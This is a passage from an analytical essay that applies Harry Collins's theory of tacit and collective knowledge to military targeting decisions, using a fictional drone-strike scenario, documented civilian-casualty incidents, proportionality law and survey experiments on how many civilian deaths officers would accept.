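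Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and a person has it only by taking part in that society. Collins draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, most people write 10, 12, 14, 16. A child told to keep adding a 2 might write 82, 822, 8222, which in a sense obeys the instruction. At a sports match the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?", the next words of a familiar chant. A longer instruction could rule out any particular misunderstanding, but somebody would still have to know what kind of occasion it was. Usage also changes over time, so a written list of correct responses goes out of date.

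Collins thinks that nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that a genius might prove him wrong tomorrow. He compares the social to gravity in Newton's time, when the effects were obvious but no one could say what caused them.

The three kinds usually occur together. A cyclist in traffic needs balance, which is somatic. She also has to judge whether a driver has seen her, whether his wave means "go ahead" or "get out of the way", and how much pushing in people on that road will tolerate. If she moves abroad, she keeps her balance but has to learn the traffic again among the people in it. Collins uses driving in China as a similar example. He also analyses a master baker's work, much of which a machine can do, and argues that the collective part is judging how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable.

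All three kinds feel the same to the person who has them. The physician Stephen Henry, reviewing Collins's book in the Polanyi Society journal, notes that a doctor examining a rash cannot tell which kind he is drawing on. So when a soldier says he "just knew" a car was a threat, his statement gives no evidence about which kind of knowledge he used.

### The baseball bat

The philosopher Charles Lowney, the other reviewer, thought that Collins had underrated the body. His example was a martial artist who meets a strike he has never seen before with a response that is both new and right. Collins replied that the fighter could also win by smashing his opponent's head with a baseball bat, but that this would not be a right move, because the criteria for a right move are collective.

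The example shows, as intended, that success and correctness are different. It is weaker evidence that the standard cannot be written down, because a rulebook can forbid bats in a few words. Collins partly concedes this by calling for less crude cases. A better case might be how hard to hit a smaller partner in training, or whether to press an advantage over someone who has just hurt his knee and has not said so. Club members can recognise a fighter who judges these situations badly, but they would struggle to write a rule that covered new cases.

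Collins's argument about collective knowledge concerns only standards that come from a group and that nobody can state in full. He needs both conditions because one can hold without the other. The law's ban on attacking hospitals that are not being misused comes from a group but is easy to state, while balance is a skill that is hard to state but does not come from a group.

Collins also holds that people can acquire much collective knowledge without doing the work. Blind people can talk well about colour, and he concludes that this knowledge lies largely in a group's language and less in its physical practices. Interactional expertise is his term for the ability to talk competently about a practice without performing it. If he is right, a lawyer or a persistent investigator who spends years among pilots could come to share their standards without flying. On this view, learning the standards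 requires taking part in the group but not serving in combat.

### Salutes, greetings and repair

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had earlier divided actions into two kinds. A mimeomorphic action, such as a salute, is one that a person or machine can reproduce by repeating the same movements. A polimorphic action needs different movements in different social settings. A man who greets a colleague with the same words and the same smile every time they pass in the corridor will soon seem to be mocking her. He has to vary what he does in ways that other people would still recognise as a greeting.

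An action's difficulty does not determine whether it is mimeomorphic or polimorphic. Typing out a clean printed page takes a person months to learn well, but Collins counts it as mimeomorphic because a machine can scan the page and reproduce it. Saying good morning takes no noticeable training, yet he counts it as polimorphic. The distinction also applies to actions, not movements. A soldier makes the same movement in every salute, but deciding whether to salute an officer whom an enemy sniper may be watching requires understanding the situation.

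Machines can appear to manage polimorphic actions when people quietly make up for what the machines lack, which Collins calls repair. If three friends use a calculator to split a £10 bill, it shows 3.3333333. They know that nobody can pay a third of a penny and that arguing would be petty, so one of them puts in the extra penny. People make such repairs so readily that they credit the machine with doing the whole task. Finding out what a targeting system can do by itself therefore requires identifying what its operators correct without thinking.

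These distinctions lead to the position Collins calls social Cartesianism. Where Descartes separated minds from matter, Collins separates beings that can take part in a society's knowledge from everything else, and so far he finds only humans in the first group. A child and a dog may grow up in the same house, hearing the same talk, but only the child learns the language and the manners that go with it. Collins compares people, apart from their social life, to "complicated cats, dogs, trees, and sieves". In the introduction to his book *Understanding the Tacit*, the sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner summarises Collins's position as implying that an individual shares in the group's collective knowledge rather than holding it separately.

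### Does Collins describe knowledge or tasks?

Thornton argues that Collins shifts the question from how people know to what a task requires. A practised typist finds the keys without thinking, a beginner hunts for each one, and a robot types without a mind. All three perform the same task, but only the two people know how to do it, and they know it in different ways. Because Collins asks what the task of typing requires, he overlooks these differences.

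Collins wrote that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all", because a robot could ride by Polanyi's formula. But building such a robot changes nothing in a child who is learning to ride, so it is hard to see why her knowledge should become less tacit. Thornton blames the idea of strings. Almost any physical pattern counts as a string, so almost any process of cause and effect counts as making something explicit, and little remains that could be tacit. He prefers to contrast tacit knowledge with what people can put into words for others who share their language.

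Collins had already answered a related complaint from Lowney. He replied that if he can ride a bicycle he knows how to, whether or not he knows how he does it, and that he is interested in how knowledge passes between people, not in what it feels like to have it. He also wants to treat knowledge as a kind of "stuff" that people pass around while insisting that only humans know anything, and he admitted that he did not think he had found the right way to reconcile the two.

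Collins's focus on tasks is partly an advantage in asking whether judgment can be separated from the people who practise it, because an army that wants a machine to recognise tanks cares whether the task gets done. But Thornton's objection matters when the judgment has to be written down or taught to a person. A robot that can ride a bicycle does not help a child learn to ride, and a program that identifies tanks does not show that a recruit could learn to do so from a manual. Collins's word "explicable" covers both cases, so anyone who calls a skill explicable ought to say whether they mean that a machine can do the task or that the judgment can be put into a text or taught to a person.

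### Is bodily skill irreducible too?

In his 2011 review, and at greater length in *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Lowney objects that Collins concedes too much by treating the body as a mechanism and reserving what cannot be stated for social life. Following Polanyi, Lowney thinks the step from clues to a whole cannot be fully spelled out at any level, including that of muscles and eyes.

He finds a similar structure in neural networks, programs that adjust large numbers of numerical connections until their outputs improve. Single inputs, like single clues, mean little alone but together produce a result such as a recognised face. Corrections based on the network's errors pass back through it, rather as a karate student finally gets the power of his hips into a punch after months of following his teacher's instructions. Programmers cannot readily interpret the "hidden layers" between input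 and output, and rules written afterwards to describe the network only approximate what it does.

Collins claims that building a machine is a way of making knowledge explicit. That suits a machine whose designer chose every part for a reason, but it is much less convincing if the builders set up a learning process and cannot say what the result has learned. Collins would reply that such programs run on ordinary digital computers, so anybody could in principle list every step. He also wrote that nobody would build a machine without being able to use and interpret what it does.

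A complete list of a network's steps would contain everything needed to copy it, so by Collins's standard the knowledge would be explicit. But the list would contain almost nothing that a judge or commander could read as a reason, so it would not help a court find out why a strike took place.

Lowney's case rests on a comparison of structures, not on experiments, so it does not prove that networks and bodies work alike. He does not claim that machines now know things, only that they imitate the process without awareness. He agrees with Collins that computers cannot yet do what people do with collective knowledge, and the two disagree mainly about what it would mean if computers could. Collins thinks it would show that the knowledge had been explicable all along, while Lowney thinks the machine might have become a new kind of thing that nobody could explain completely by its parts.

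### A shared standard or many similar habits

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues against the idea that a group has knowledge of its own. He argues that Collins, like many philosophers before him, confuses "collective" with "social". The evidence shows people learning from, imitating and correcting one another. These are facts about individuals who interact, and they don't require some further thing that all of them possess. Philosophers have tended to reason that people could not understand one another without certain shared assumptions, and then to treat those assumptions as a fact about the group.

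On Turner's alternative account, each person builds up habits from her own history, and these habits are similar enough for people to get along. Two neighbours who learned English from different parents heard different sentences and speak slightly different versions of the language. When they misunderstand each other, one of them notices and adjusts. Turner (2012) extends this account to explanation in *Making the Tacit Explicit*. A person puts her tacit knowledge into words by composing a statement for a particular audience, using her ability to understand what they will follow, rather than by reading out a sentence already stored in her head. A good instructor may therefore explain the same judgment differently to a pilot and to a lawyer, and neither explanation is complete.

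Collins can answer that no individual can change the standard alone. A woman who decides that "yes" will now mean "no" has made a mistake, however firm her habit, and everyone else goes on using the word as before. Turner can accept this and explain it by the habits of the many other people who correct her. Neither answer settles the matter, because both men expect the same thing in most cases. Both would expect an officer posted alone to drift from the standard, Collins because the officer has lost touch with the group's knowledge and Turner because nobody has been correcting his habits.

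Collins's and Turner's accounts differ a little on variation inside a unit. On Turner's view, experienced members ought to vary, and those who deal with each other most should be most alike. If members of one unit gave widely different answers about the same strike, each fully confident and unaware that the others disagreed, the idea of a single standard would be hard to defend. Close agreement would fit both views. Turner's account also makes the judgment look easier to separate from the unit, since a few people with the right habits could take them to another organisation and pass them on by correcting others. Collins would add that the newcomers will start to change the standard as soon as they have learned it.

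### Taxis without drivers

Driving is the clearest case in which a prediction of this kind has turned out wrong. According to Lowney, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars because driving takes bodily skill. Collins did not think bodily skill was a barrier, but he still thought that a computer would not drive through traffic to a destination, because dealing with other road users takes social knowledge.

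In 2026 Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities. They merge, give way, creep forward at junctions and pass double-parked vans in ordinary traffic, within areas that the company has chosen and mapped in detail. When a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can send a question to a remote employee, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a route while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. Other employees clear up after breakdowns and study the cases that went badly, and engineers then change the software.

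A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much depended on these people. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but sometimes ask staff to confirm this, and that the requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Human drivers, with no one to ask, worked out the order among themselves by edging forward and waving, though not always well.

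Collins could therefore say that people are still doing the repair, since remote staff handle the odd cases, engineers keep the cars up to date with a changing society, and other drivers make allowances for cars they know to be cautious. This is true, and it shows that the cars have not joined the society of drivers as a newcomer would. The prediction still fails, because on an ordinary trip a car deals with strangers' intentions for many minutes without help, and it learned to do so largely from recorded and simulated driving, not by growing up among drivers. Lowney concludes that Dreyfus and Collins were "not really" wrong, since they had picked out important skills, and that their mistake was to present those skills as a line science could never cross. This verdict is generous, given that their claim was about what computers would never do.

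The taxis suggest that a machine can reproduce much of a group's standard when the group has left a large record of its behaviour and mistakes soon become visible. Driving meets both conditions, and drivers also want to be understood, so they signal, slow down and keep to their lanes. A fighter trying to pass for a farmer wants to be misread, and the record of past judgments about such people may include many errors that nobody discovered.

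## Which parts of a targeting decision depend on the group

Spotting a fighter who is posing as a farmer is only one part of deciding whether to attack him. Other parts, such as calculating how far a blast will reach, are ordinary engineering. Some parts may therefore be easier than others to put into a manual or a machine, and breaking down a single decision helps to show which.

### A man digging beside a road at night

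Suppose a drone crew is watching over twelve soldiers on a night patrol through farmland. The infrared camera shows a man digging beside the road, nine minutes ahead of the patrol. He has a long tool in his hands and something the size of a bucket next to him. Three people are asleep by a cart about forty metres away. The patrol leader wants to know whether the man is burying a bomb and, if so, whether the crew will attack him.

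This case is fictional, but similar ones have happened. In May 2009 an aircraft attacked a farmer in the Afghan province of Paktya because troops suspected him of planting a roadside bomb. He died of his wounds, and NATO's International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) found that he had not been planting one (*Coalition strike kills Afghan farmer*). That November, ISAF (2009) confirmed a rocket strike on nine people near Lashkar Gah whom it believed to be laying a bomb. It said it had not known of any civilians nearby, but the media reported civilian casualties. *ISAF Officials Investigate Civilian Casualty Claims* (American Forces Press Service, 2009) reports that in December a helicopter crew fired on men in Kandahar province who, by the first accounts, were burying a bomb, and that troops then found civilians in a car next to the site. The November and December reports each appeared the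 day after the strike, too early to establish who the victims were.

The fictional crew's decision has seven parts. They have to see what the man is holding, estimate the blast, know what the last unit learned about this road, and work out his purpose. They also have to judge how much certainty is enough and how many bystanders they may put at risk. Finally, they have to decide whether to hold fire even if an attack would be lawful.

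### Three questions for each part

If an intelligent civilian who has never worked with the unit could make part of a targeting decision from the manuals, orders, maps and reports, the knowledge that part requires is explicit. But she might fail only because nobody wrote the knowledge down.

**Could a trained person keep the skill when cut off from the unit?** The drone's camera operator might spend a year at a remote post where she can practise on recorded video but hears nothing from her colleagues. If she is as good at the end as at the beginning, the skill is her own.

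Part of a targeting decision depends on the group if the right answer would change when the group's practice changed and the facts did not. English writers once spelled "public" with a final k, and the correct spelling changed because their habits changed. Whether a bridge can carry a lorry does not depend on anyone's habits in this way.

Only a yes to the question about practice is a sign of collective knowledge. Collins's claim also requires that knowledge to be tacit, so the answer to the question about documents must be no.

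A unit's conduct can change the right answer simply by changing the facts, so keeping the facts fixed takes some care. If a unit starts shooting at everyone who digs at night, farmers will stop doing it, and a man who still digs at night is then more likely to be a bomber.

### The object, the blast and the last unit's knowledge

Recognising a spade in a blurred infrared picture takes a trained eye, which an outsider could not get from a manual. The camera operator would keep the skill at her remote post if she went on practising. Whether she is right depends on whether the object is a spade, not on her unit. Of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, this part of the decision draws mostly on the somatic kind.

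Identifying an object and judging what it implies are separate steps. After a helicopter attack on a family compound in Kandahar, NATO said that the four people it killed had been carrying "plastic jugs" and that it assumed they were planting bombs. The family said that all four, three of them children, had been asleep, according to *US Kills Five Afghan Cucumber Farmers in Air Strike*. An investigator could in principle establish whether anyone was carrying a jug. Concluding that a person with a jug was planting a bomb would take a further inference, since people also carry water in jugs.

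The blast is the easiest part to write down. Engineers compare explosions by a scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the explosion and W is the mass of explosive. Two explosions of the same type produce the same peak pressure wherever Z is the same, so a weapon with eight times as much explosive produces a given pressure at twice the distance, because the cube root of eight is two. Fragments follow different rules and can be the greater danger to people lying in the open, so weapons staff also need trial results. With those, the outsider could estimate the danger to the three sleepers as well as the crew could.

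The last unit's knowledge of the road is relational tacit knowledge. Suppose its soldiers knew that water reaches the fields at this bend only at night, and that men come out with spades to let it in. They could have explained this, but by the end of their tour it was too familiar to mention. The outsider could use the information if someone told her. The camera operator would remember it at her remote post, although it might stop being true while she was away.

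Villagers hold such knowledge too. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), is for people who clear improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or home-made bombs. In one of its scenarios, an Afghan community still does not use a main route through its village after the fighting has ended. Residents who stayed during the war report that there were explosions along it. An aerial photograph would show only an empty road, but the residents can explain why it is empty.

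Sometimes people pass on the necessary knowledge and it makes no difference. In September 2019 an American air strike in eastern Afghanistan killed twenty workers who were sleeping on a mountainside after a day of harvesting pine nuts. Their employer, Aziz Rahman, had told Afghanistan's intelligence agency days earlier that they would be there. Hours before the strike he heard that there was a drone overhead and called again. According to Gulf Today's *Anger grows at civilian deaths by US, Afghan forces* (2019), he told reporters that the official laughed and said, "Don't worry they are not going to bomb you." If his account is right, an allied agency had been told explicitly that the workers were there, so tacit knowledge isn't needed to explain the failure. An investigator should rule out this kind of failure before blaming a lack of shared understanding.

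### What the unit knows and what the villagers know

Whether the man is burying a bomb is a fact about him and does not depend on the unit's habits. But the signs anyone could use to tell depend heavily on another group, the village.

Suppose farmers in a village take turns to draw water from a shared channel, and each must open the bank with a spade when his turn comes, even at two in the morning. A neighbour would know whose field it was, whose turn it was and whether that family always sent two people. If the villagers changed the rota, the same man digging at the same hour would look out of place to them. So the villagers' practice determines what counts as ordinary behaviour, but not what a particular man is doing. For a military unit, the villagers' customs are facts to learn, like the depth of a river.

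Armies have written some of this down. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-07.6* (2015), a manual on protecting civilians, warns that farmers may work at night during planting and harvest, and that units unused to seeing civilians at night may mistake them for enemies. The Army's 2012 manual on civilian casualties has a similar example of a farmer avoiding the heat of the day, which the human rights lawyer Horowitz singled out for praise in *Avoiding Civilian Casualties*. The *IED Indicators and Ground Sign Awareness Handbook*, from the bomb-clearance specialists at GICHD, covers places where the ground channels people into a narrow path, markers that help a bomber to aim, and ways to work out the age of disturbed earth. A soldier who has studied all this knows that the man might be a farmer and that the bend would suit a bomber, but she still does not know whether he is a farmer or a bomber.

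*Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a report by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that draws on dozens of interviews with military personnel and other experts, traces many mistaken judgments of hostile intent to unfamiliarity with the local society. Some troops who had deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan before 2011 said that their cultural training should have dealt more with common behaviour and less with social norms. For example, a soldier who has learned how to greet an elder may still not know when people water their fields.

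Watching for longer does not necessarily help. In August 2021 the US military followed Zamarai Ahmadi around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone killed him in his courtyard, a strike it later admitted was a mistake. It had intelligence that attackers planned to use a white Toyota Corolla, which Time notes is a popular car in Afghanistan. Anyone who drove in Kabul would have known that this description fitted many other people.

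The same problem arises with "signature strikes", in which forces attack people whose behaviour fits a pattern without necessarily knowing who they are. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, found in 2015 that forces carrying out such strikes had confused civilian and combatant conduct in certain cultures, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. Airwars, which records civilian harm, lists 53 incidents involving agriculture, including the alleged killing of a young shepherd in Syria during a night operation in November 2025. The shepherd's entry draws on a Facebook post, and the list cannot show how many incidents began with a misread custom.

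A unit can therefore be expert in its own standards but unfamiliar with the villagers'. Its members may train newcomers carefully and correct one another, and still all misread the man with the spade. Their agreement would not be evidence about him, because they all lack the same knowledge. If so, moving this part of the judgment out of the unit would lose less than Collins's theory might suggest, since the unit never had most of that knowledge.

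Local soldiers, interpreters and village elders can supply some of the missing knowledge, and Collins's idea of interactional expertise suggests that an outsider could learn a good deal by talking with villagers for long enough. But an informant may have a quarrel with the digger's family. The bomber may also be a villager who knows the rota and has chosen an hour when a man with a spade won't look suspicious.

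### How much certainty is enough

Suppose that the crew now think it 85 per cent likely that the man is burying a bomb. They still have to decide whether that is enough. A simple calculation shows what the decision involves. Let p be the probability that he is a bomber, F the weight they give to killing a farmer, and B the weight they give to leaving a bomber at work. The expected cost of firing is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of holding fire is pB. Firing has the lower expected cost only if

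p > F / (F + B)

If killing a farmer is four times as bad as leaving a bomber at work, the crew must be more than 80 per cent sure that their target is a bomber, and they are sure enough to fire. If it is nine times as bad, they must be more than 90 per cent sure, and they are not sure enough to fire.

B depends partly on the alternatives. If the patrol can stop, and engineers can check the verge in daylight, leaving the man alone adds little risk and the threshold rises towards certainty. The US Army recommends "tactical patience" of this kind in its 2015 manual and advises units to create distance or time so that nobody has to decide in a split second.

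No crew does this calculation, and many people would object to weighing the farmer's life in this way. The calculation is still useful because it separates the facts from the standard. The crew could not learn from the screen how much worse it is to kill a farmer than to spare a bomber.

The written rules only partly determine a targeting decision. Horowitz quotes the Army's 2012 instruction to consider a person a civilian "if there is any doubt", but soldiers can hardly take this literally, since there is nearly always some doubt. The American rules of 2005 allowed troops to use force in self-defence against an "imminent" threat, and explained only that this did not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. The Harvard clinic criticised this as too vague and noted that NATO's definition was narrower, so an American and an allied soldier in the same joint operation could be applying different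 standards.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting*, the philosopher Baker (2018) argues that the certainty people can demand varies with the situation. He was responding to Human Rights Watch's claim that identifying a lawful target often depends on cues such as tone of voice and body language. Baker points out that a soldier at a checkpoint may be able to use such cues, but a sniper cannot hear his target, and a drone pilot is even less able to use them. A helicopter crew that launches a homing torpedo after a brief sonar contact does not choose a particular submarine. He concludes that nobody should hold autonomous weapons to standards of certainty that do not apply to weapons already in use.

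Baker's argument depends on what armed forces already do and what others accept. This gives some support to the idea that practice sets the standard. But forces may have become used to acting with too little certainty, so someone could accept all of his examples and still conclude that drone crews should have to know more before they fire.

A standard of this kind can also conflict with local habits. DVIDS's *ISAF rejects cover up allegation* (2010) gives ISAF's version of remarks by Rear Admiral Greg Smith in a dispute over a night raid in Paktia. In that version, Smith said that if an armed individual steps out of a compound where an assault force is waiting, "that is often the trigger", and the force need not wait to be fired on. ISAF complained that a newspaper had left out the word "armed". But where householders keep guns, a man who hears strangers outside at night may well come out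 armed, without knowing that this meets the assault force's standard for a threat.

If the crew's colleagues came to expect 95 per cent certainty where they had once accepted 80, they would no longer think the same picture of the same man justified firing. The camera operator at her remote post would not know this, and would still have the sense of what was enough that she had when she left.

### Bystanders and the reasonable commander

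Now suppose the man is certainly burying a bomb, and a missile would probably kill one of the three sleepers. Lawyers commonly test proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would decide.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out the standard of proportionality in its 2000 report. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but a farmer ploughing nearby should not make an ammunition dump immune from attack. Between these clear cases, the committee listed questions it thought were unsettled, including what relative values to give to military advantage and civilian harm, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians.

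The committee proposed that the "reasonable military commander" should determine these values. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to agree on them, and that commanders from different national traditions would not always agree in close cases. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many other cases that an attack was clearly disproportionate. Experiments have since found wide disagreement about acceptable numbers of bystanders.

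A NATO crew bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica just as a passenger train reached it, then bombed the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee's members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

The law refers to practitioners through the standard of the reasonable commander, who could be understood as either typical or ideal. If he is a typical commander, the law follows whatever commanders generally accept and changes when they do. If he is an ideal commander who weighs lives properly, a whole army could fall short of the standard. The word "reasonable" suggests the ideal commander, but in a close case a court has few ways to find out what he would do except to ask real commanders.

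Sloane's *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* examines one attempt to give the standard more content. The philosophers Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit proposed that soldiers should take as much care of civilians on the other side as they would of their own citizens. The crew would have to imagine that the three sleepers came from their home town. Sloane thinks this may be a useful check on a commander's judgment but cannot be the legal standard. His clearest objection is that intuitions vary too much from state to state. North Korea's rulers would probably expose their own people to terrible risks, but that would not entitle them to impose the same risks on others. He adds that no armed force has ever met Walzer and Margalit's standard and that most people accept some partiality towards fellow citizens.

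Sloane concludes that the law must contain some outer limits on civilian harm, even if nobody can state them precisely. If he is right, the group's practice can change the right answer only within those limits. An army could come to accept or reject the death of one sleeper to stop a bomb, but no change in its practice could make it lawful to destroy the village to kill one man with a spade.

### The naked soldier

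Finally, suppose the sleepers wake and leave. The man is a bomber, he is alone, and attacking him would be lawful. He puts down the spade, takes off his shirt and washes in the channel. The camera operator finds she does not want him to die while he is washing, and the patrol can easily take another road.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer collected the recollections of soldiers who had a chance to shoot an enemy and chose not to. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath behind the lines, disliked the idea of shooting a naked man and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot an enemy soldier who ran past holding up his trousers. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, was aiming at an Austrian who was lighting a cigarette. He told his corporal that he would not shoot a man alone like that and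 asked whether the corporal would, but the corporal also refused.

Killing any of these men would have been lawful, as Walzer accepts. The soldiers held back because for a moment they saw a fellow human being instead of an enemy. The outsider could not have learned this from the manuals of the time. But Orwell didn't learn it from his comrades either, and he could presumably have felt the same in another unit. In the same position, Graves held his fire and his sergeant shot. On this evidence, sparing the naked soldier looks like an individual's conviction rather than a shared standard.

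Restraint of this kind can become a shared standard, however. The sociologist Tony Ashworth described how British and German troops on quiet stretches of the Western Front left each other's ration parties alone and told the units that relieved them about the arrangement. A newcomer who fired at breakfast time had made a mistake in his comrades' eyes, though he had broken no law and his generals would have approved. If the arrangement collapsed, the same shot became normal. Whether the shot was a mistake clearly depended on the practice, which neither side could maintain alone.

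| Part of the decision | Could an outsider do it from the documents? | Could a trained person keep it when cut off from the unit? | Does the right answer change when only the group's practice changes? | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the object in his hands | No | Yes, with practice | No | Mostly somatic |
| Estimating the blast | Yes | Yes | No | Explicit |
| Knowing what the last unit learned about the road | Yes, if someone wrote it down | Yes, until the road changes | No | Relational |
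| Reading his purpose | In part | In part | No for the unit's practice; what counts as ordinary changes with the villagers' | Partly collective, but the villagers' |
| Judging how much certainty is enough | In part | For a time | Yes, within legal limits | Collective, partly written |
| Deciding how many bystanders to put at risk | In clear cases | For a time | Yes in close cases | Collective in close cases |
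| Holding fire although an attack is lawful | No | Yes, if it is her own conviction | Only where the group has a custom of restraint | Individual or collective |

### From a group's standard to a judgment that cannot move

Collins's theory suggests an argument that the collective parts of this decision cannot leave the group:

1. Some parts of the judgment are right or wrong only by a standard that a group sets.
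2. The group sets it by what its members do, accept and correct, and no text states it in full.
3. The standard changes as the group's practice changes.
4. A person can therefore keep up with it only by taking part in the group.
5. A manual, an officer posted alone, another organisation or a machine does not take part in the group.
6. So the judgment cannot be detached from the group.

The first step holds for some of the parts in the table, within legal limits, and does not require a group mind. According to Turner, Collins offers his account to the "ontologically bashful", presumably people unwilling to believe in a collective consciousness. The second and third steps are plausible for the question of how much certainty is enough, because expectations can shift before anyone revises the rules. The fourth step is weaker, because an officer who reads her old unit's reports and telephones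 her colleagues every week might keep up quite well without taking part in any decision. The fifth holds only if nobody keeps the machine or the distant officer informed.

The last step does not follow from the others, because a standard can come from a group and still be used far from it. English is an example. Its speakers together settle what its words mean, no dictionary covers every use, and usage changes all the time. Yet people far from any English speaker learn much of the language from books, and computer programs now write fluent English after training on text. Latin has had no native speakers for many centuries, but scholars can still tell good Latin from bad.

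The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a copy of the group's standard starts to go out of date once it leaves the group, so someone has to keep correcting it from the group's current practice. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book, describes individuals as "parasites" on knowledge that Collins locates in society. If that is true of every soldier in the unit, depending on the group is no special defect in a machine. But a soldier's colleagues correct her every day as a matter of course, while somebody has to arrange for the machine to be corrected.

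Speakers of a language, like drivers, have left a much larger and more reliable record than targeting staff have. More importantly, a unit can be wrong about whom it should kill, whereas English speakers as a whole cannot be wrong about what "table" means in English, because their use of the word gives it its meaning. A perfect copy of the unit's judgments would include its errors, so matching the group would not be enough to make the copy good.

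### Orders and conscience

Someone may object that orders set the standard and the group merely carries them out. If a general requires more certainty from tomorrow, the right answer changes tomorrow, for a reason an outsider can read in the order. Orders can have this effect. The Harvard clinic credits senior commanders' directives in Afghanistan, which restricted checkpoint shootings, night raids and air strikes, with helping to reduce civilian casualties. Where an order fixes a number or forbids a type of attack, the group's tacit knowledge may add little.

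But someone has to interpret most orders, and the clinic describes leaders in the field as both conduits and interpreters of the rules of engagement. Several of the veterans it interviewed had received little or no training on hostile intent. They presumably learned what "imminent" meant on patrol, from the shots that their sergeants praised or questioned. If nobody is punished for breaking an order, soldiers will also learn from one another how far they can ignore it. Horowitz complained that the Army's 2012 manual discussed punishment as a response to local anger and not as a way to prevent deaths. Orders and practice therefore set the standard together, and an outsider who has only the orders cannot tell how much each contributes.

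The objection from conscience is harder to answer. If the group sets the standard, a soldier who opposes the group seems to be mistaken, like the woman who decides that "yes" will now mean "no". Yet some of the people soldiers most admire opposed their own side. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and the Vietnamese villagers they were about to kill, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Thirty years later the US Army gave him a medal for it.

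A defender of Collins can point out that Thompson relied on a wider group's standard, since the laws of war and his own army's rules forbade what those soldiers were doing. But a dissenter may also oppose the wider profession, and she may be right. McMahan, in *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles*, argues that some of the principles Walzer defends permit violations of individual rights, though they may still be sensible accommodations to the circumstances of war. If so, soldiers can have good reasons to keep a shared standard that is an incomplete guide to what they may do to people.

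The "yes" entries in the table therefore show only that what practitioners count as enough certainty or too many bystanders depends on the group. A soldier needs to know the group's standards to work with the others and predict what they will do. She also needs to be able to judge that those standards are wrong.

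## Experiments on proportionality, target identification and shooting decisions

If a community's shared practice determines how much certainty is enough and how many bystanders a commander may put at risk, people who learned to make these decisions together should give similar answers to the same case. Their answers should also differ from those of outsiders and of practitioners who learned in another community. Agreement alone might mean only that the facts settle the question, as when every engineer who inspects a bridge finds the same crack. A difference from outsiders might mean only that practitioners know more. Turner would expect looser agreement among the community's members.

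Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with written scenarios, pictures of aircraft and simulated shooting. They tested people one at a time.

### How many civilians for a headquarters

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (*Unreliable Protection*, 2020) asked whether people who understand the rule of proportionality apply it in the same way. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and a roughly representative sample of 960 US citizens. The officers had served 17 years on average, and 62 per cent had combat experience.

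Each participant read about two wartime attacks by an army, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base, in random order. The scenarios ruled out any less deadly way of gaining the same military advantage, because people often confuse proportionality with the separate duty to avoid unnecessary harm. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could allow the attack only if no civilian died, allow it with almost any number of civilian deaths, write down the highest number of civilian deaths they would allow, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

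No measurement can show that 50 deaths is the right limit and 60 is too many, so the researchers could not mark the answers right or wrong. Instead, they looked at whether the members of each group agreed, whether they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, and whether they ignored details that should not matter, such as the order of the scenarios and whether the attack was in the past or the future. They also asked some participants whether they would permit an attack that killed 30 civilians, because people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just read.

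The officers did well on every measure except agreement. About 97 per cent of them accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, against 74 per cent of the citizens. Officers and academics mostly avoided the two extreme answers and gave a number, whereas about half the citizens chose one of the extremes. On average, the officers and academics also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the citizens did not reliably do so. The researchers found no sign that irrelevant details swayed the officers, though the mention of 30 deaths swayed the academics and the citizens.

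The numbers varied widely. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives them for the participants who named one. The table shows the median answer and, in brackets, the range of the middle half of answers.

| Group | Highest acceptable civilian deaths, headquarters | Highest acceptable civilian deaths, small air base |
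|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| US citizens | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

About a quarter of these officers would allow no more than 30 deaths for the headquarters, while another quarter would allow 200 or more. Their median was almost the same as the citizens', so military training had changed the kind of answer people gave much more than the typical number. A few enormous answers raised the mean to 11,448 among the 99 officers who named a number for the headquarters, and a single answer of one million would account for most of that.

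The two armies differed sharply. For the headquarters, the middle half of the Americans' answers spread over 950 deaths, and the middle half of the Israelis' over 83. People who name larger numbers usually disagree by larger amounts, so Statman and colleagues also divided each group's spread by its median:

relative spread = (75th percentile − 25th percentile) / median

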